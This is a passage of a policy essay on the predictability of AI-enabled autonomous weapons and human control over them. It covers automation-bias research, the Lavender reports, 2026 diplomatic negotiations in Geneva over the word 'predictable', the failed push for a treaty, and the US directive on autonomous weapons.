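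Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In rounds with advice, the cadets changed their answers 14 per cent of the time and the public 23 per cent, according to the paper's tables. The paper's text gives lower figures, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but on either count the cadets switched about 60 per cent as often as the public.

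Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch if the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent, compared with 4.6), and whether the adviser was an AI made little difference. Members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of the trials analysed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and think the cadets' training may be one reason.

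This is encouraging, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they had less reason to defer to anyone. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had far more experience of AI.

The researchers chose at random whether advice was right, so an adviser described as "extensively tested" was wrong as often as an untested one. The cadets were sensible to trust it more, but the description was no guide to its accuracy. An operator who trusts a drone because of a claim in its manual that it is well tested could be making the same mistake, unless the test conditions resembled those where the drone is being used.

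Experts seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Studies of experts doing something like their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. This suggests that motivated professionals do check a system's output, but it doesn't show that they could check it properly in ten seconds.

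Specialists disagree about whether some well-known accidents show too much trust in machines or too little. Puscas attributes the Vincennes shootdown to a confusing display and too much trust in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues attribute it to too little trust, and say the system had correctly identified the airliner but the crew rejected that identification. Simply teaching crews to trust machines less would not be a safe remedy.

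Operators can also pay less attention as a weapon becomes more reliable. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, reports an argument that, for this reason, AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Whether this is true depends on how quickly attention falls as the machine improves. Suppose a drone raises 1,000 alerts, 10 of them wrong, and the operator stops nine of the wrong ones, so one wrong strike goes ahead. If engineers halve the error rate but the operator relaxes and stops only three of the five wrong alerts, two wrong strikes go ahead. If the engineers instead cut errors to one in 2,000 alerts, the drone would make fewer wrong strikes than at the start even if the operator checked nothing.

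A commander therefore has to test the drone and its operator together. Trainers could insert false matches into long, dull exercises and count how many the operator stops. Puscas reports that interface designers have tried to keep operators alert with prompts and small search tasks, but that the lasting solution is to give operators meaningful work.

### Lavender and the value of a brief check

The best-known reports of hurried human checks concern Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly recommended suspected members of armed groups in Gaza as targets. People decided whether to attack and used separate weapons to do so, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using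 AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also think that the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Public evidence does not settle the matter.

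If the officers' account is right, the content of the check was at least as worrying as its length, because confirming that a target is male cannot reveal that he is the wrong man, however long the check takes. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came earlier, when somebody chose how much uncertainty to accept for everyone on the list. A person approving one strike might then have had little influence over the main source of error.

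### Control of the trigger or of the whole process

Lewis argues in a study for CNA that diplomats pay too much attention to the final decision to fire. People often get that decision wrong, and Lewis gives examples from Afghanistan and Iraq. In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province saw people who seemed to be digging on a ridge, near a place fighters had attacked them from. The soldiers thought one was carrying a weapon, and attacked. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the soldiers killed one and wounded four.

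Lewis credits better planning with much of the later fall in civilian casualties caused by the international force in Afghanistan. Starting in 2009, the force studied normal life in an area before operating there and planned alternatives to heavy weapons, such as placing snipers in advance. Its missions did not appear to suffer as casualties fell over time.

Lewis also cites a study of air attacks in Afghanistan, which found that drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite the drones' excellent cameras. The study attributed the higher rate to complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing. Lewis concludes that states should concentrate on reducing mistaken attacks and should spread human control across the whole targeting process.

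This is a good argument for careful planning, especially for autonomous weapons, because operators exercise most of their control before launch. It is a weaker objection to Roff and Moyes than it appears, because they also want human control over design, training and accountability. Unlike Lewis, they insist that earlier orders cannot replace human judgement about each attack.

Lewis's evidence does not show that armed forces can do without a final human check. Like Bode and Watts's accident cases, his examples leave out the attacks that somebody called off. In the Uruzgan case, the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in the bright clothes that Afghan women often wear. They stopped too late to prevent the attack but may well have prevented more deaths. The 2009 reforms added earlier checks but still left soldiers to decide whether to fire, so the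 fall in casualties does not show what would happen if planning replaced that decision.

Lewis sensibly proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons make mistaken attacks, and introducing the autonomous ones first where there are few civilians.

### When people plan the harm

In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, written for the international conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, Conroy (2024) makes the more basic objection that concentrating on predictability "is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes". Conroy, who published the proposal for advance directives under the name Devitt, argues that people planned some of the most shocking harm to civilians involving AI in current wars, and that the AI did exactly what they asked. She adds that commanders and organisations will disagree about how much predictability is enough.

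Conroy names no cases, but her main point is hard to dispute. A commander can aim a perfectly predictable weapon at a school, and better forecasts would only make the attack more effective. If Israeli commanders did knowingly accept a high risk of error when using Lavender, more predictable software alone would not have changed their minds. Preventing such harm depends on commanders' orders, the law and others' willingness to enforce it.

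Predictability still matters for enforcement. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town can claim that the deaths were an accident, and investigators may struggle to prove otherwise. Conroy herself says that commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to be morally and legally responsible for using it. A reliable forecast that the market drone will kill six people at the tea stall gives its commander a strong reason to cancel the launch, and a commander who launches it anyway cannot claim that the deaths were unforeseen.

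## Predictability and human control in international and national rules

States could require commanders to have a forecast like that before launch. Diplomats in Geneva came close to recommending this rule in 2026, and much of their argument was about the word "predictable".

They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and several other arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to agree on elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group and drafted its texts.

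### How the word came and went

| Draft | What it said about predictability |
|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Effects should be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" |
| December 2025 | Effects should be "adequately anticipated and controlled" |
| July 2026 | The weapon should operate in an adequately predictable and reliable way |
| August 2026 | Its effects should be predictable too, and "adequately" is gone |
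| 3 September 2026 | "Predictable" and "traceable" stay, but "explainable" is gone |
| 4 September 2026 (adopted) | People should be able to understand the weapon's anticipated effects |

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) no longer refers to predictable weapons. It would instead have states ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, for instance by limiting its targets, area, duration and number of engagements. The campaign Stop Killer Robots objected in March 2026 that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects also depends on its predictability, reliability and traceability.

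Predictability returned in the draft report of 7 July, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the session's documents. In August the Chair strengthened the wording by adding a weapon's effects. He explained that the earlier version had covered only how a weapon operates, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debates. The addition mattered because a weapon can operate exactly as its makers expect and still have effects that nobody foresaw.

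By 3 September he had given up explainability. A second United Nations transcript shows that the United States said that afternoon it would prefer to delete the whole subparagraph, and that Israel agreed. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru defended it, and the Chair set it aside for further talks. The group adopted its report the next day. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had the predictability requirement removed on that last day.

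### Why some states opposed it

Russia's delegate said that the country still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them, and offered to help define them. The United Arab Emirates also noted that the group had no agreed definitions, and Britain said that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely.

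This complaint was reasonable but easy to meet. On 3 September a speaker from Nottingham University defined predictability roughly as the ability to anticipate reliably how a weapon will behave and perform under foreseeable conditions of use. States could have used this definition as a starting point, even if they disagreed about the details.

Türkiye said that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and that without a word such as "adequately" the clause might seem to require a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system. Australia, France, Japan and Singapore also wanted a qualifier. Pakistan, one of the clause's firmest defenders, replied that it was not seeking absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier, which left very little disagreement on this point.

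The US delegate raised a more fundamental objection, that there should not be "an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" because the law of armed conflict contains no such rule. The United States was willing to work with some of the concepts if the text tied them to distinction, proportionality and precautions. It proposed that states test the reliability of weapons, including how they identify, select and engage targets, so that people could understand the weapons' limitations and use them lawfully.

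The American proposal kept reliability but left out predictability. A drone can be reliable on average and still go wrong often in crowded streets. The proposal did mention a weapon's effects "in different circumstances", which a careful tester would take to include crowds. But reliability was the only property states were to measure, so a less careful tester could report only the average.

Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law, for instance when estimating harm to civilians, without being able to predict a weapon's effects. Pakistan said that a commander can judge an attack beforehand only if the weapon's behaviour can be anticipated (predictability) and the weapon then behaves that way consistently (reliability). It added that investigators can hold somebody to account afterwards only if they can reconstruct what happened (traceability) and why (explainability).

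Both sides accept that commanders must be able to foresee the effects of an attack. They disagree about whether states should also describe the kind of weapon that allows this. The American view that they need not has some merit, because the law applies to attacks, and a weapon too unpredictable for a town may be safe to use in an empty stretch of sea. But if no rule covers the weapon itself, the commander alone must judge its predictability at the moment of launch, and the commander probably has the least time and the least technical knowledge of anyone involved. A rule about the weapon would also give the officials who buy it a reason to ask for evidence of its predictability years before it is used.

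### What the experts adopted

The adopted definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating it. The system must also be able to do so "in a way that results in loss of life", as quoted by EJIL: Talk!. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair put on record hours before the adoption that the group understood this passage to refer to what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. A state therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by saying that it was intended for another purpose.

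The Chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category, and the weapon determines which members of it to attack, the weapon still falls within the definition. It is unclear whether the definition covers the market drone, because people chose the fighter but the drone determines which passer-by he is. A state that wanted to keep such a drone outside future rules could argue that its officers had already determined the target.

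The December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep a weapon's use and effects lawful. The group changed this to "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Israel explained on 1 September that the old phrase could suggest continuing human control over the weapon while it operates. Britain also supported the change and argued that human control is only one of several kinds of control that may be needed. Singapore pointed out that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air defence engagement that lasts seconds.

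The ICRC partly agreed. It said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. In practice, this means setting limits before launch, which the ICRC called a minimum that states should not treat as optional. It also asked the group to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the Chair's August text had left out.

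The following week, the Chair summarised the result for the convention's parties at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report contained a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. It also contained measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Italy added that the report lets people exercise their judgment and control directly or indirectly. An operator who sets the street and the hour and then turns to other work could claim to have exercised indirect control.

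The December draft prohibited the use of a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. This was the closest the text came to banning unpredictable weapons. The United States called the rule unclear and said it created a new prohibition where existing ones were enough, but the rule was still in the draft on 3 September. The Chair's summary mentions prohibitions without listing them, so it is unclear whether this one was kept.

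France listed several subjects that the report leaves for later, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, and the technical features of tests. All three affect how well operators can predict whom a weapon will attack. An operator who has practised with one version of a drone's software can be badly wrong about the next, and if a weapon changes its own search area, the commander's original estimate of who is there no longer applies. Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September, so that limit was probably among the last to be dropped. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

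The report creates no obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control.

### What "anticipated" and "understood" leave out

A speaker from Utrecht University made the best argument that little was lost. According to a United Nations transcript of 2 September, the speaker said that being able to anticipate a weapon's effects essentially means that the weapon is predictable. The law already presumes this ability in its rules on proportionality and precautions. The speaker thought it more useful to spread the substance of the four concepts through the text than to list their names in one subparagraph. On that view, the prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate covered predictability, and the paragraphs on testing and bias covered much of reliability.

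This works well as long as those other paragraphs stay and readers take "anticipated" in a demanding sense. But whether a weapon is predictable in a given place is something a tester can find evidence about, whereas an effect is anticipated if somebody expects it, even for poor reasons. Suppose the commander sincerely expects the market drone to kill only the fighter, although no one has compared the fighter's photograph with his brother's. The anticipated effect is then one dead fighter, and the commander can weigh that against the military advantage and find the attack proportionate without ever having considered the most likely mistake.

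During the September talks, Canada suggested the phrase "reasonably anticipated". Adding "reasonably" would close much of the gap, because a reasonable expectation must rest on evidence. It would also fit Singapore's point that the law judges commanders on what they could expect beforehand and does not require perfect prediction.

A requirement that the weapon be "understood" is weaker still. An operator may fully understand that the drone confuses brothers in poor light, and so meet the requirement, but another rule would still be needed to forbid launching it at dusk outside the family home. Existing law supplies such rules in general terms, and the deleted clause would have connected them to something an engineer can test.

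It also matters who must understand the weapon. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood", partly by training its operators. The Chair's summary of the adopted report says only that people can understand its effects. A government might consider that condition met if the manufacturer's engineers understand them, even if the soldier who launches the weapon does not.

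Traceability has no obvious substitute. Britain described it as the ability to track and reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's outputs. Utrecht's speaker thought the rest of the text covered this concept least, and proposed that states keep operational logs good enough to review what a weapon did. In the case of the porter whom a drone killed because its tracker had given him the fighter's number, a full log would let investigators see the number jump from one man to the other and warn every other unit. Without a log, they might find only that the match was strong and that the porter was dead. Operators get better at predicting what a weapon will do mostly by learning from mistakes like this, so losing traceability weakens prediction as well as accountability.

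The loss was limited because the clause only recommended what states "should" do, in a non-binding document. Its main value was as a starting point for a treaty. Ireland said it wanted the concepts kept in some form so that its successors could carry them forward. Supporters can still propose them again, but they now have to regain agreement on wording that most delegations had been ready to accept.

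### The failed attempt to start treaty negotiations

Before the review conference in November 2026, many states wanted to turn the experts' elements into a binding treaty. The UN General Assembly had called for completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 parties to the convention.

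Austria argued that technology was moving too fast for more discussion, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Panama proposed that the experts meet for no more than five days if they were only going to repeat themselves. The ICRC wanted any treaty to keep the existing elements and add what the experts had left out, above all a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

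Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, saying that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States praised the experts' work and asked for more of it, with a mandate lasting several years, more sessions each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This position is more constructive than Russia's, and the exchanges might well teach states something about how others test their weapons. But the US position postpones the question of binding rules while armies keep buying and fielding the weapons.

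Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russian objections caused the attempt to agree on a negotiating mandate to collapse on 21 November, after an all-night session. The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition.

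The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The experts will keep drafting until 2028, and the parties left them to recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

Predictability can therefore return to the convention's text only if the states that opposed it change their minds. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. South Africa, South Korea and India had warned against splitting the talks this way. A treaty without Russia or the United States would not bind two of the countries whose weapons matter most, but it might still influence them. It could also set a standard of predictability that its members' armies would have to meet.

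### What American rules require

Until there is a treaty, the most specific rules are national ones. The best known is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, a point the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses because news reports have often claimed otherwise.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot. Operators must be trained, and the controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

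The directive's testing requirement is close to the clause that American diplomats opposed in Geneva. It requires weapons to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. An unpredictable weapon probably could not meet that requirement. The American objection in Geneva was therefore mainly to writing predictability into an international text as something separate from existing law, and less to the idea itself.

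Scharre (2023), a defence analyst who annotated the revision, points out that it also softened this standard. The old version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would work as anticipated, while the new one requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is more accurate, since no test programme can ensure how a weapon will behave, but somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive does not specify, for example, whether 300 test flights without a failure would be enough to justify using a weapon in a market street.

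Scharre also notes a useful added requirement that a weapon complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. For the market drone, this would rule out one of the worst possibilities, in which the hour runs out without the fighter appearing and the drone attacks the closest match it has found.

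The US government ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. By law, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Secretary must also report to them every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Since a department can rewrite its own directive without asking other countries, the testing standard depends on the policy of the administration in office. The requirements that a weapon function as anticipated and stop when time runs out matter more to prediction than the better-known requirement about human judgment, because testers can check whether a weapon meets them.

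Suppliers can also set limits. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refuses to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying that today's models are not reliable enough. The government says it will not accept such restrictions from a contractor. On Anthropic's reasoning, the company could change its policy if the models improve. But a more reliable model would not by itself enable an operator to predict whom a weapon will attack in a particular street, so the company would still need to ask where the weapon would be used and what its users knew about the people there.
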